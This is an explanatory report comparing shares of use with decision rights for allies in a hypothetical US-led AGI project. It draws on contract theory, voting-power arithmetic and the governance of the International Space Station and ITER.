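# Shares of Use and Decision Rights for Allies in a US-Led AGI Project

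## A share of use and a say in decisions

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all economically useful mental work at least as well as people. In a joint AGI project, several governments would pool money, chips, staff and sites to build such a system. The *lead state* would be the partner that pays most, manages the project or hosts it. In most versions of the idea, that is the United States.

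Suppose South Korea supplies memory chips, Japan money, Britain research staff, and Canada land and electricity for data centres. Each will want something in return. Washington can promise an ally a share of what the project produces, or it can give the ally a say in how to run the project and what to do with the result. The two offers may look about equally generous when the partners sign, but the difference starts to matter when they disagree.

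By early December 2026 no government had announced a US-led allied AGI project. Perhaps the nearest thing is the national initiative to build a scientific platform described in the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025). Japan joined it as the first international partner under a deal the department announced in *United States and Japan Announce Historic $1 Billion Partnership*. The San Francisco Declaration, which the United States and nine partners signed on 15 November, covers supply chains, not a joint system, according to the Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026).

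Diplomats often call these allies *middle powers*, a term with no agreed list of members. Here it means states that have rich economies, good science and something the AI industry needs, but cannot match the United States or China in building *frontier models*, the most capable AI models at a given time. The main examples are the UK, Japan, South Korea and Canada, and some have closer ties to Washington than others. At the G7 summit in June 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, two leading AI developers, urged a US-led coalition on AI rules, and Canada agreed, as Constantin reported in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (2026). The meeting produced no binding commitments. Yet Canada is not part of Pax Silica, the US-led grouping behind the San Francisco Declaration, and Bean notes in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that critics have raised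 this omission. The UK, Japan and South Korea all signed the declaration.

### The two rights

A *share of use*, or utilization share, is a right to a fixed part of what a facility produces or can do. In an AGI project, it might be a tenth of the computing time, guaranteed access to the finished models for a country's firms and ministries, or a cut of the revenue. Governments already offer one another this kind of access. *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (IANS, 2026) reports that the United States and 16 other countries, including Japan and South Korea, endorsed an initiative in October 2026 that aims, among other things, to widen researchers' access to advanced computing.

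A *decision right* is a right to take part in or block decisions about safety, deployment or strategy. The strongest is a *veto*, the right to stop a decision by withholding consent. A vote is usually weaker, and a seat without a vote is weaker still. People who outline joint AGI projects tend to borrow from the International Space Station, where partners hold fixed shares of use, or from ITER, the fusion reactor under construction in France, where members cast weighted votes.

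"A say" is too vague to bargain over, though, because the decisions differ a good deal in who bears the consequences.

Safety decisions determine when to stop a training run, what to test before continuing, and who sees the results. A small share of the output would not protect a country from an accident with a very capable system, so an ally has a reason to want a say in these decisions even if it wants nothing else from the project. A share of use does nothing to lower that risk. It may even give the ally a reason to oppose pauses, since a partner repaid in output loses money and computing time whenever the project stops.

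Deployment decisions settle who may use the system and for what, so they directly affect what a share is worth. Suppose an ally has a tenth of the computing time, but the lead state bars use of the model for cyber defence and drug research. The ally's share is then worth much less than it expected when it bought in.

Strategy covers military use and dealings with rivals, such as whether to threaten China with the system or to offer China access in exchange for limits on its own programme. An ally could face retaliation for a use it never approved. But the lead state will presumably concede least on strategy, so an ally that asks for a single veto over everything may lose a say over testing that it could have had by asking for that alone.

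### What the contract leaves out

Written terms cannot fully replace a say in decisions, because nobody can list in advance everything that will need deciding, especially for a technology that does not exist yet. An ally that took only a share of use could still insist on some conditions in the agreement, such as no military use without its consent and a pause whenever a test reveals danger.

In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, the economists Grossman and Hart (1986) address this problem by dividing rights over an asset into specific rights, which the contract lists, and residual rights, which are all the rest. They define ownership as holding the residual rights. In their simplest example, a publisher contracts with a printer for a set number of copies of a book. New information then makes another print run profitable, but the contract doesn't cover one. The owner of the printing press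 decides whether to do the extra run, and can charge more for it because he can refuse.

The reasoning about the press also applies to a data centre in Texas. Suppose an agreement gives Japan 10 percent of the centre's computing time for ten years, and in the fourth year the project's researchers find a way to have the model train its own successor with little human help, which no clause mentions. Japan still has its 10 percent, but a share of use is a specific right, however large the percentage, so it doesn't give Japan a say in whether to go ahead. That decision belongs to whoever holds the residual rights, which is the data centre's owner unless the agreement assigns them elsewhere.

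Thirty years later, Hart's Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017), reduced the issue to who has the right "to decide about the missing things". In his example, a power plant locates next to a coal mine and signs a long contract for quantity, quality and price. Ten years on, the ash content of the coal turns out to matter, but the contract doesn't mention ash. The mine can supply the dirtier coal, which is cheaper to dig, and demand a high price to switch to cleaner coal. The plant has little choice, because hauling coal from another mine would cost too much. Economists call this *hold-up*.

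An ally that builds its hospitals, tax office and armed forces around the project's models is in the same position as the power plant. Its share of use is valuable, but the more it relies on that share, the worse its alternatives become and the more a dispute with the supplier would harm it. So a share of use, though meant as repayment, can reduce the ally's bargaining power over time.

Hart also considers an investor offered a share of the mine's future profit, which is the case closest to the ally's. He thinks the share may not be enough, because the manager could pay herself a large salary, or reinvest the profits and never pay dividends, without changing the investor's percentage. Votes protect the investor because they let him replace the manager. The lead state of an AGI project could similarly keep the strongest model for itself and share the second-best, or deduct computing time for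 "security needs" before dividing the rest.

None of this shows that allies *should* have control, and the lead state could use Grossman and Hart's model to argue for refusing it. In the model, two firms sign a contract, each invests in ways the contract cannot describe, and they later make the decisions the contract left open. Grossman and Hart assume that renegotiation at that stage costs nothing and that both sides know the same facts, so the firms reach the efficient decision regardless of who owns what. But ownership changes how they split the gains, and each firm chooses how much to invest at the start based on the split it expects. Giving one side more control therefore reduces the other side's incentive to invest. An American negotiator could fairly answer that if any ally can block the project to extract concessions, the United States will put less into it or build alone.

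A possible compromise is to give allies a veto that takes effect only when a specified test finds a specified danger. This would resemble a model by Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton, described by Hart, in which the manager runs the firm in good times and the investor takes over in bad ones. Venture capital contracts often work this way, with the investor gaining votes or board control if earnings or net worth fall below a set level. But while outsiders can verify earnings, they may not be able to verify a dangerous capability, particularly if the lead state runs the test.

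### Votes that never count

If the ally does get a vote, it may be a weighted one. International projects often use *weighted voting*, in which members hold different numbers of votes, usually in proportion to contribution or use. This is an unreliable way to turn money into influence, because a member's share of the votes can differ greatly from its *voting power*, meaning how often its vote can change the outcome.

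Suppose a project has three members. The lead state has 52 votes, a larger ally has 30 and a smaller ally has 18. Under a simple majority, the lead state can pass or defeat any motion on its own. The allies have contributed nearly half the resources and hold nearly half the votes, but they cannot change a result, even by voting together.

But under a two-thirds rule, the lead state needs 67 votes, so it must win over one of the allies. Either ally is enough, since 52 and 30 make 82, and 52 and 18 make 70. The usual way to measure voting power, which goes back to Lionel Penrose in 1946 and John Banzhaf in 1965, is to list every combination of members that can pass a motion and count how often each member's departure would defeat it. The table applies that count to four rules.

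| Votes needed, out of 100 | Combinations that pass | Lead state (52 votes) | Larger ally (30 votes) | Smaller ally (18 votes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 (simple majority) | Any that includes the lead state | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 67 (two thirds) | Lead state with either ally or both | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| 75 (three quarters) | Lead state with the larger ally, or all three | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 100 (unanimity) | All three | 33% | 33% | 33% |

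Under the two-thirds rule, the ally with 18 votes has exactly as much power as the ally with 30, so the larger ally gains nothing from its 12 extra votes. Neither has a veto. If one refuses to support a motion, the lead state can turn to the other, and it will probably choose whichever asks for less. The allies can block a motion only by voting against it together. A three-quarters rule gives the larger ally a veto and leaves the smaller one with no power again, so the allies cannot make a higher threshold a common demand. Under all four rules, the allies can at best block motions. Their combined 48 votes cannot pass anything the lead state opposes, including a motion to halt.

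This happened to Luxembourg from 1958 to 1972. It held one of the 17 votes in the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community, where 12 votes carried a proposal from the Commission, the Community's executive. Every other member had either two or four votes, so their votes could never add up to 11, the only total at which Luxembourg's vote would have mattered. Luxembourg did have a real say wherever the treaty required unanimity, so assessing a member's influence requires looking at the rule for each kind of decision.

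The percentages could be misleading because the count treats every combination of members as equally likely. Two allies that always vote together are in effect one member with 48 votes, which is enough for a veto under a two-thirds rule.

### Formal and real authority

Even a vote that can change the outcome is worth little to a government that does not know what it is voting on. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes the right to decide (formal authority) from effective control over decisions (real authority), which depends on information.

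Their model has a superior and a subordinate, for example a board and a manager, who must choose one of several projects or none. From outside the projects look identical, and at least one would be very bad for the superior. With effort, she learns what each project would bring with probability *E*, and the subordinate learns it with probability *e*. If she is informed, she picks her own favourite and gets the full benefit *B*. If only he is informed, he proposes *his* favourite, which gives her on average a fraction α of *B*. She accepts, because choosing blindly could turn out far worse. Her expected payoff is

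*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B* − *g*(*E*),

where *g*(*E*) is the cost of her effort to find out. The middle term is the part in which she signs and he decides.

In a made-up example, if the superior understands the choice one time in ten and the subordinate nine times in ten, the subordinate's preferred option is adopted 81 percent of the time, even though the superior could always overrule him. If she comes to understand half of the choices, that falls to 45 percent.

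In a joint AGI project, the superiors would be ministers or officials on a governing council, and the subordinates would be the engineers, probably American, who train and test the model. Aghion and Tirole list conditions that shift real authority to subordinates, including an overloaded superior, an urgent decision, and several superiors who must all agree before they can intervene. An allied council asked on a Thursday to approve a training run on Monday would meet all of these. Requiring unanimity is especially awkward because it gives each ally a veto if the council must agree to approve a run, but lets any member, including the lead state, keep a run going if the council must agree to interrupt it.

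Formal authority can also reduce the information its holder receives. In the model, a subordinate whose aims differ sharply from his superior's may tell her less, for fear that she will use what she learns to overrule him. An ally with a veto over deployment might thus receive less informative test reports. Its best protection would be to have its own staff help run the tests. Such staff could give an ally some real authority even without a vote, but a lead state with the formal right to decide could still overrule the ally once it knew enough to prefer something else.

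### Three tests of control

*Real control* is a partner's ability to change what the lead state does when the two disagree, as distinct from a right on paper. Three questions help to tell whether the partner had it.

1. **Does the right bind when the lead state disagrees?** A duty to consult does not, and neither does a promise to seek consensus if the lead state may act once the seeking is over. The answer can vary with the subject: a partner may have a binding vote on the budget and none on military use.

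2. **What happens if there is no agreement?** This is the *default rule*. If nothing happens without agreement, a refusal has force. If the existing plan continues, everything depends on what the plan is, and if the chair decides, the partner has had a conversation. For AGI safety the default may matter more than the voting rule. An ally that must consent to each new training run can prevent one by doing nothing. An ally that wants to halt a run already under way, where the default is to carry on, needs the lead state's agreement to stop.

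3. **Can the partner make a refusal stick, by law or by holding something the project needs?** Law means a treaty or court ruling that the lead state's own officials will obey. The alternative is something physical, such as chips still to be delivered, a site on the partner's territory or people whom nobody can replace. It could also be a copy of the *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, since whoever has a copy and enough computers can run it.

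The theory of ownership handles the last question least well, because it deals with firms, whose contracts courts normally enforce. Grossman and Hart say in passing that a machine's owner has every right over it that he has not given away and that "the government or some other party has not taken by force". The possibility of seizure is a minor matter for a firm, but a serious worry for an ally that owns a fifth of a data centre on American soil, because the government that could seize the ally's share is also its partner.

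Hart observes that the power plant would gain little from buying the mine if the mine's manager were indispensable, because she could keep demanding more as an employee. Her position is weak only because someone else could usually do her job. Similarly, an *in-kind contribution* (hardware, materials, services or staff instead of cash) gives a partner leverage only while the lead state needs more of it and cannot get it elsewhere. Money already spent and chips already installed give none. The Times of Oman reported that the signatories of the San Francisco Declaration, who include Japan and South Korea, want to diversify supply chains to reduce excessive dependencies. They have coercion by outsiders in mind, but a lead state with three friendly suppliers of a component can also do without any one of them.

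A partner can have influence without passing all three tests. If it has no vote but is the only source of a vital part, it can bargain over almost anything, provided it can withstand the consequences of withholding the part. A binding veto that the partner has no leverage to enforce lasts only as long as the lead state chooses to honour it, which could be a long time between close allies, or could end with an election. Past cases are informative mainly where the partners wanted different things, because decades of unanimous decisions may mean that the lead state gave way in private or that nobody tried to refuse.

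## The International Space Station: fixed shares of use and a chair who decides

The International Space Station is a research laboratory in low Earth orbit, with modules from five partners: the United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and a group of European governments that act as one through the European Space Agency (ESA). NASA, the US space agency, leads the project. The partners wrote separate, detailed rules for shares of use and decision rights. They fixed shares of use to a tenth of a percent, but left most disagreements about running the station to an American chair.

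Ronald Reagan invited US allies to join the space station project in January 1984, and the United States, Europe, Japan and Canada signed a first agreement in 1988. Russia accepted an invitation in 1993. All five partners signed a replacement agreement on 29 January 1998. Its text is a schedule to the Government of Canada's *Civil International Space Station Agreement Implementation Act* (1999). NASA negotiated the detailed terms in a separate memorandum with each of the other partners, so it is the only party to all of them.

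### How hardware became use

Under the 1998 agreement, a partner earns the right to use the station by supplying hardware for it. Some of this hardware is for users, mainly laboratories and outside platforms for experiments. The rest is infrastructure, such as solar panels and robot arms. Laboratories and electricity are of little use in orbit without each other, so the partners traded one for the other.

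NASA and ESA's *Memorandum of Understanding*, signed on the same day as the agreement, sets the rates of exchange. ESA and Japan each keep 51 percent of the space in their own laboratory. In return for power, cooling and other services, they give 46.7 percent to NASA and 2.3 percent to Canada, which supplied the station's robot arm but no laboratory.

These four partners, without Russia, also share what the infrastructure produces. They first set aside what the station needs to keep working, which they call housekeeping, and then divide the rest by fixed percentages, starting with electricity and crew time.

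| Partner | Share of the pooled resources | Share of laboratory space |
|---|---|---|
| NASA | 76.6% | 97.7% of its own, 46.7% of Europe's and 46.7% of Japan's |
| Japan | 12.8% | 51% of its own |
| ESA | 8.3% | 51% of its own |
| Canada | 2.3% | The equivalent of 2.3% of NASA's, Europe's and Japan's |
| Russia | Not in the pool; keeps 100% of what it supplies, apart from agreed services to NASA | 100% of its own |

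The percentages originally came from a formula. JAXA, Japan's space agency, has published extracts from the memorandum that NASA and Japan signed in 1989. The memorandum gave NASA 20 percent of the resources for its equipment for experiments outside the station, gave Canada 3 percent, and split the other 77 percent equally among the American, European and Japanese laboratories. Japan and ESA each kept half of their laboratory's third, or 12.8 percent. The rest went to NASA, for a total of about 71 percent.

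By 1998 Japan still had its 12.8 percent, but ESA had lost about a third of its share and NASA had gained slightly more than ESA lost. Frankle (1999), writing as NASA's general counsel in *Legal Aspects of Space Station Utilization*, said the United States could use about 75 percent of the station outside the Russian part because of its share of the total investment. NASA also received credit for managing the programme and fitting the pieces together. An ally that hopes for a share of use in proportion to its contribution should therefore ask early how much credit the lead state will claim for managing the project.

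A fixed percentage does not guarantee a fixed amount, either. If maintenance takes up more of the astronauts' week, all four partners lose research time in proportion to their shares. NASA bears 76.6 percent of any loss, so it has a strong reason to limit maintenance time. A lead state that took computing time from an AGI project's shared pool for its own security agencies would have no such reason to hold back, because it would keep the time the pool lost.

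### Europe's bargain

ESA agreed to supply a laboratory, later named Columbus, along with cargo carriers and uncrewed vehicles that could push the station into a higher orbit. NASA's Space Shuttle was to launch the laboratory. In exchange, ESA agreed to provide the structure and fittings of two of NASA's connecting modules, Node 2 and Node 3, and some laboratory equipment. A large part of Europe's in-kind contribution therefore went toward the launch and did not increase its share of the station.

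ESA received the use of just over half of a laboratory and about a twelfth of the four partners' operating resources, such as crew time and electricity. If the partners have 60 hours of crew time a week for research, ESA gets about five and NASA gets 46. ESA may use its hours and electricity in any module, including NASA's. It also has a right to about a twelfth of the cargo space on flights to and from the station, though it must fly the cargo itself or pay another partner to do so. NASA and ESA planned for an eventual crew of seven, with three places for Russia and four for the other partners. Over time, Europeans would fill roughly one in twelve of the non-Russian places, and Canadians one in 43.

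ESA chooses who uses its share. Each year it submits a plan for using its allocation five years ahead, and approval is automatic if the plan stays within the allocation and does not conflict with anyone else's. NASA cannot reject a European experiment just because it would prefer the electricity to go to something else.

The agreement that the Government of Canada enacted also covers military use. Each partner decides whether a proposed use of its own module is for peaceful purposes, but may not use this power to cut others off from the station's shared resources. NASA could keep a European experiment out of the American laboratory on these grounds, but it could not stop ESA from running the experiment in the European laboratory or deny it power there. ESA could likewise refuse an American experiment in the European laboratory, even though NASA has the use of 46.7 percent of it. ESA has this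 decision right over deployment because Europe owns the laboratory. Canada has the use of a little of everyone's laboratory space but owns no laboratory, so the module's owner always decides whether a Canadian experiment there is for peaceful purposes.

ESA may barter or sell any part of its allocation, on whatever terms it can get, and keep the money. If it wants more crew time, it can buy some from Japan. The main restriction is that all the partners have to agree before a company or government from outside the partnership uses a laboratory. Frankle explained that this keeps a partner from selling time to a state that the others find objectionable. It gives every partner, even Canada with its 2.3 percent, a veto over outside users.

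ESA also owes 8.3 percent of the partners' common running costs, which include control centres, joint planning and the launch of crews and supplies. The four partners divide these costs in proportion to their shares of the pooled resources. ESA's right to use the pool and its duty to pay both begin when its laboratory is working in orbit, so it does not pay for service it cannot use.

ESA can pay its bill in services instead of cash, by carrying cargo, providing communications or sending staff to the joint operations centres. This suits governments that would rather spend money on their own industry than pay it to NASA. But a service counts only on terms that ESA agrees with NASA, and ESA still owes any balance. If a partner stops fulfilling its obligations, the others meet to discuss what to do, and they may cut its allocation.

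### Who decides when the partners disagree

The main body for running the station is the Multilateral Coordination Board, on which each of the five partners has one representative. A partner's share of use, such as ESA's 8.3 percent, does not affect its say on the board, whereas members of the satellite organisation Intelsat had votes in proportion to their use. The partners are supposed to reach consensus. If they cannot do so in the time available, "the Chairman is authorized to take decisions", and the chair is always NASA's representative.

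This also affects the two panels below the board, one for operating the station and one for planning its use. They too work by consensus, and they send any issue they cannot settle to the board. An ally that holds out on a panel therefore moves the dispute to the board, where NASA can decide it. Both sides know this from the start, so a panel's consensus may already reflect what the chair would have ruled.

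The allies did get some protection, because a partner may refuse to apply the chair's decision to its own modules while the dispute goes through consultation. Suppose NASA wants to switch some equipment off for a week of maintenance, and the chair approves this over ESA's objection. ESA can keep the equipment in its laboratory running while officials, and then the heads of the two agencies, try to settle the dispute. In the meantime, ESA's refusal blocks the maintenance only if NASA can't do it without the European laboratory.

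The chair also cannot decide issues that are not mainly technical or to do with the programme, "including such issues with a political aspect", which go to consultation only. NASA and the Russian Space Agency's *Memorandum of Understanding* gives as examples use by outsiders and whether a use is peaceful. But NASA and its partners named nobody to decide whether an issue is technical or political, and many would be both. An AGI project would face the same difficulty in deciding whether to release a model, which engineers could call a question of test results and diplomats a question of the balance of power.

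Finally, the board cannot change a right that the memorandum specifically gives a partner. The chair can rule against ESA on a timetable but cannot reduce its 8.3 percent share. That would require a written amendment, which ESA could refuse to sign.

Some of these limits were missing at first. In the passage of the 1989 memorandum that JAXA reproduces, the chair could decide any issue the board failed to agree on. The passage includes no exception for political issues and no right for a partner to hold back its own modules. Japan could hold back only while it appealed a decision of a separate board, which dealt with design and construction. By 1998 Russia and the allies all had the stronger terms. The most likely reason is that Russia had joined and was in a better position than the allies to refuse an American chair.

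The partners' rights also cover only the hardware listed in the agreement, so no partner has a right to use later additions. Any addition needs the consent of the United States and of any other partner whose hardware it would affect. Applied to an AGI project, this rule would leave Japan without even a share of use in a successor model. The United States could also block any Japanese addition, while Japan could block an American one only if it interfered with Japanese equipment.

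### Safety

NASA is responsible for the station's overall safety rules and draws them up with the other partners. Each partner writes more detailed rules for its own hardware and certifies that the hardware meets them. These rules must be at least as strict as NASA's. NASA then certifies the station as a whole, including the other partners' modules and experiments.

A partner can therefore hold itself to a higher standard than NASA does, but it can't impose that standard on NASA. To tighten the overall rules, it must go through boards that NASA chairs. If ESA thought that an American module endangered the crew, it could object, appeal and probably keep its own astronauts at home, but it couldn't shut the module down. ESA may find this tolerable because an accident on the station would kill few people, and Americans would probably be among them. An ally in an AGI project would be accepting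 the same arrangement for a system that could harm its whole population.

In an emergency, the partners follow procedures they have agreed in advance. If no procedure fits, they consult, and if there is no time for that or they cannot agree, NASA decides. There is a strong case for this rule, because when a module is losing air, somebody has to choose quickly, and a bad decision may be better than none. The rule is difficult to copy because someone must also decide whether there is an emergency. A leak is easy to recognise, but in an AI project the lead state might say that a rival's progress was the emergency and that the safe response was to skip a test.

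The allies did better on information. Partners take part in safety reviews that concern their own hardware and must give one another the safety information those reviews require. They may keep their experimental data confidential, except data needed to operate the station safely, which others may use only for safety. They also send their own experts to the joint control and planning centres, and ESA can count their cost towards its running costs. On Aghion and Tirole's reasoning, such staff could be worth more to ESA than its seat on the board. An AGI ally could ask for the same credit for safety researchers it places inside the project.

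### Useful and indispensable hardware

The 1998 agreement ranks the partners' contributions in diplomatic language. European and Japanese hardware "will significantly enhance" the station, Canada's is an "essential part" of it, and American and Russian hardware is its "foundation".

Canada gained little from being essential to the station. Its robot arm was to play the main role in assembly, and NASA covered the standard cost of launching Canada's hardware, but not ESA's or Japan's. Yet Canada's share of use was only 2.3 percent, and it had the same limited rights on the board as everyone else. Once the arm was in orbit, Canada could have withheld spare parts or engineers, but it could not realistically have taken the arm back.

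Russia supplied things the station would need again and again. The thin air at the station's altitude slows it down, so without regular pushes it would eventually fall. Under the memorandum between NASA and the Russian Space Agency, Russia agreed to provide engines and fuel for these pushes and to help keep the station pointing the right way. It also provided living quarters for the first crews of three, early data links for the American modules and a docked Soyuz capsule as a lifeboat. A control centre in Moscow would share command of the station with the one in Houston.

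Russia got correspondingly better terms. It gives up no space in its laboratories, and it keeps all the resources its modules produce apart from the services it agreed to provide. It had half the places on the first three-person crews, while ESA had no automatic place until its laboratory was working. Russia also certifies the safety of its own part of the station, using procedures it agreed with NASA, although NASA keeps overall responsibility.

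On the board, however, Russia got almost the same clause as ESA, with an American chair and the same right to hold back its own modules. It had also made itself dependent on NASA for extra electricity and for backup power to essential Russian systems. A dispute in 2001 showed that Russia's position was much stronger than the documents suggest. Read alone, they might suggest that Russia had separated its property from everyone else's and otherwise accepted American leadership.

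### The Tito dispute

Dennis Tito, an American investor, bought a flight to Mir, Russia's space station. When Russia abandoned Mir, it moved his trip to the International Space Station and scheduled it for April 2001. Brown (2001) gave the price as $20 million in *NASA loses bid to stop joyride flight of Dennis Tito*.

NASA did not want Tito on the station so soon. When he arrived with his Russian crewmates at the space centre in Houston in March, NASA refused to train him, according to Cowing's *Dennis Tito’s Space Vacation is GO* (2001). It proposed October instead, and Tito declined. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Space squabble*, Michael Hawes, the NASA official who chaired the board, called the dispute "a hard test" of the partners' agreements. When the dispute began, the partners were still relying on a provisional arrangement. The 1998 agreement entered into force on 27 March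 2001, according to the US government's print of the *Space Station Agreement* (1998).

Only Russia wanted the flight. The board's decision paper, attached to ESA's *International Space Station partners grant flight exemption for Dennis Tito* (2001), records that Europe, Canada, Japan and the United States all raised concerns. Tito had not finished the training that draft rules required, the crew would be unusually busy, and the legal arrangements were incomplete. Russia asked for an exemption on 20 April. The chair sent the request to the crew panel, where decisions need consensus, and the board met on 23 and 24 April.

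Under the rules, Russia should have lost, because it needed the other partners' approval, and without a consensus the decision would have fallen to a chair whose own agency opposed the flight. But all five partners approved it, and Tito took off on 28 April, the date Russia had planned.

The reason is probably that NASA needed the Soyuz. Brown reported that Tito's flight was also delivering a new capsule to serve as the station's lifeboat. NASA could object to the passenger, but Russia controlled both the launch and the modules where Tito would mostly stay. Cowing wrote that when reporters asked what the United States would do if Russia rejected its conditions, a NASA safety official said only that heads of state would probably have to deal with it. He concluded that the flight had been a fait accompli for some time, and Brown wrote that NASA had no options left.

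The objectors won some concessions. Tito had to have an escort in the American modules and accept limits on what he did. He also had to pay for anything he broke, according to Fox News' *Space station officials approve tourist visit to space station*. The partners agreed to finish their rules for visitors by June and to propose no more amateur flights until they had adopted those rules. AFP (2001) reported that the head of the Russian space agency confirmed in May that there would be no more tourists until Russia and the United States had agreed on rules. Russia later flew other paying visitors under its own contracts, according to NASA's history of these flights.

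NASA dropped its objection and also cut back the crew's work during Tito's visit, postponed tests of the newly installed robot arm, and charged neither Russia nor Tito for the disruption. So Russia had real control in this case, even over how NASA used its own time and equipment. In its announcement, ESA presented the outcome as evidence that the partnership's procedures worked. The procedures did produce an agreement by unanimous vote, but four of the five partners had argued against the flight.

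One tourist's visit can't show how far this power reached. NASA may have given way partly because avoiding a week of inconvenience was not worth a crisis with Moscow. Russia was also using its own rocket and modules, and might have had less success if it had tried to stop an American experiment or redirect American spending. Russia both owned hardware and was indispensable, so the case can't fully separate the value of each. Still, NASA's need for the Soyuz matters a great deal. If Europe had tried to send a tourist in a capsule that nobody needed, NASA could have refused to let it dock.

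### Applying the three tests

Europe, Japan and Canada have rights that bind NASA, but mostly over use. The board cannot change their percentages, and plans that stay within them do not depend on the chair's goodwill. Each ally can block use by an outsider, and those that own laboratories can block any use of them that they consider non-peaceful. NASA can overrule an ally's objection on the operation of the station as a whole.

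When the partners cannot agree, the default depends on the type of decision. If they disagree on a technical matter, the chair decides, and in an emergency NASA does. If they disagree on admitting an outside user, that user is not admitted. No rule settles political disputes, because the partners only promise to keep consulting. The outcome then depends on who can act alone, which gives an advantage to the partner with the rocket, the power supply or the control centre.

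The allies are weakest on the third test. Under the memorandum between NASA and ESA, unresolved disputes go from officials to the heads of the agencies and then to the procedures of the intergovernmental agreement. The memorandum names no court or arbitrator of its own. Each side's obligations also depend on funding from its legislature, so if Congress withholds the money, NASA can fail to keep a promise without breaching the memorandum. The partners have also waived most claims against one another for damage, with exceptions such as wilful misconduct.

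The allies also have little to withhold. ESA could switch off its laboratory, but it would lose its own 51 percent of the space there, while NASA would lose 46.7 percent and still have a laboratory of its own. Withholding ESA's cargo vehicles would put more pressure on NASA because the station needs regular deliveries. But Russia and Japan also planned to carry cargo, so NASA could more easily manage without Europe.

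Russia had no better legal right to overrule NASA, but in 2001 it could make refusal very damaging for NASA. That advantage would have shrunk if NASA had found a lifeboat other than the Soyuz. NASA had planned to build one but later cancelled it, along with the habitation module and the centrifuge, and so needed the Soyuz for longer. Russia's leverage thus depended partly on American budget decisions, which makes it a risky model for an ally that hopes to supply an AGI project's one indispensable part.

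## ITER: weighted votes and parts built by the members

Seven members are building ITER, an experimental reactor in southern France, which they hope will show that nuclear fusion can be a source of energy. According to ITER, Europe contributes about 45.6 percent of the construction cost and China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States about 9.1 percent each, with about nine-tenths of the total provided as finished components and buildings. Every member gets all the scientific results and intellectual property regardless of its share, whereas on the space station what a partner gets depends on how much it contributes.

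The members are therefore left to bargain mainly over decisions. The United States is also in the unfamiliar position of being one of six junior partners to Europe, which takes part through Euratom, its atomic energy community. Japan and South Korea are members too. Canada was in the negotiations from the start but left in December 2003, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2006). Britain belonged through Euratom until Brexit, and ITER now signs no new contracts with British firms.

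### Vetoes for everyone

The members signed their agreement in Paris in November 2006. Its text accompanies the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006). Article 6 puts a Council of the seven members in charge, and the Council must be unanimous on:

- the appointment, replacement or extension of the director-general, who runs the project
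- the main management structure, the number of staff, and the staff and financial regulations
- the total budget for each phase, and how the members share the cost
- new members, and cooperation with outside countries or organisations
- amendments to the agreement, which every member must then ratify as well
- loans and guarantees, compensation for damage, and waivers of legal immunity
- policy on peaceful use and export controls
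- the system of weighted votes for everything else

A member that pays 9.1 percent can block any of these, just as Europe can. Amendments are on the list too, so a majority cannot take anything off it. The members elect the Council's chair for a year at a time, and unlike NASA's chair on the space station, the Council's chair cannot break a deadlock.

The other matters include the annual budget within the agreed total, the yearly update of the project plan, senior appointments below the director-general, and changes to the design. The members must do their best to reach consensus on these matters, and they vote if they cannot. The Council can also change which member builds which part, but only if the members concerned consent.

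### What the weights are worth

Article 6 requires votes to reflect contributions and leaves the numbers to the Council's rules of procedure. The negotiators' draft of those rules, attached to the European Commission's proposal, has one set of weights for construction and another for operation. The Council could still change the draft before adopting it, but only unanimously. The table compares these votes with each member's contribution and its voting power under the Penrose and Banzhaf count.

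| Phase and majority | Member | Share of cost | Votes | Voting power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction: 6 of 9 votes | Europe | 46% | 3 | 38% |
| | Each of the other six | 9% | 1 | 10% |
| Operation: 11 of 20 votes, from at least four members | Europe | 34% | 6 | 28% |
| | Japan and the United States, each | 13% | 3 | 12% |
| | China, India, South Korea and Russia, each | 10% | 2 | 12% |

During construction, a motion passes if Europe and any three others support it, or if all six others support it against Europe. So Europe has no veto, although it pays nearly half of the cost. The United States, Japan and South Korea can't block a design change together either, because Europe, China, India and Russia have enough votes to pass it.

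In the operation phase, Japan and the United States pay more than the other four junior members and each get a third vote in return, but the extra vote never changes the result. A motion needs the support of at least four members, so Europe can pass one with any three others. Without Europe, it takes any five of the other six.

The Council seems to have made little use of its weighted votes. An outside assessment in 2013 found that the Council acted only on unanimous decisions (Science, 2014). One likely reason is that a member that loses a vote still has to build its parts, and the others need it to do so willingly.

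### The host's consent on safety

ITER must obey French law on nuclear safety, radiation, licensing and the environment, and its immunities as an international organisation do not exempt it. Council decisions on these subjects need the consent of the host party, Euratom, which could therefore block a proposal to relax a safety requirement even if the six other members voted for it. The director-general must also obtain permits from the French authorities, who could refuse one even if the Council wanted it granted.

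This power came with a financial obligation. Under the cost-sharing terms in the European Commission's proposal, Europe must pay for any material increase in construction costs caused by significant changes to French regulations after the first licence application, unless the changes follow from international standards. The rule protects the junior members from paying for the host's regulatory changes, but it also gives the host a reason not to tighten its rules.

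In a recent case, the French regulator agreed to exempt the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber in which fusion will take place, from national legislation on pressure equipment, which saves time and money. The members welcomed this in the Council's statement of June 2026 (ITER, 2026). China, Russia and the United States have long experience of regulating reactors, but they could not have granted the exemption themselves.

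Giving the host the final say on safety makes sense for a reactor because the people most at risk from an accident live nearby. If an AGI project copied the clause and put its data centres in the United States, only the US government would have a safety veto, even though an accident might harm people anywhere. The allies would need a clause requiring their consent or that of a regulator they trusted.

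### Building as a form of membership

The members wanted their own industries to learn how to build a fusion reactor, so they divided the work on ITER among themselves in about 90 packages. Each member set up a *domestic agency*, with its own staff and budget, which hires companies to make that member's parts. The central body in France, the ITER Organization, specifies the parts and assembles them. Six members make the superconducting cable for one set of magnets. Japan has the largest share, at 25 percent, and China the smallest, at 7 percent.

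Each package has an agreed value, in a unit based on 1989 dollars, and a member gets credit for that value however much it spends. The member therefore bears the risk of cost overruns. *Turmoil at ITER continues* (Physics Today, 2014) reports US Department of Energy estimates for the American share ranging from $3.9 billion to $6.5 billion.

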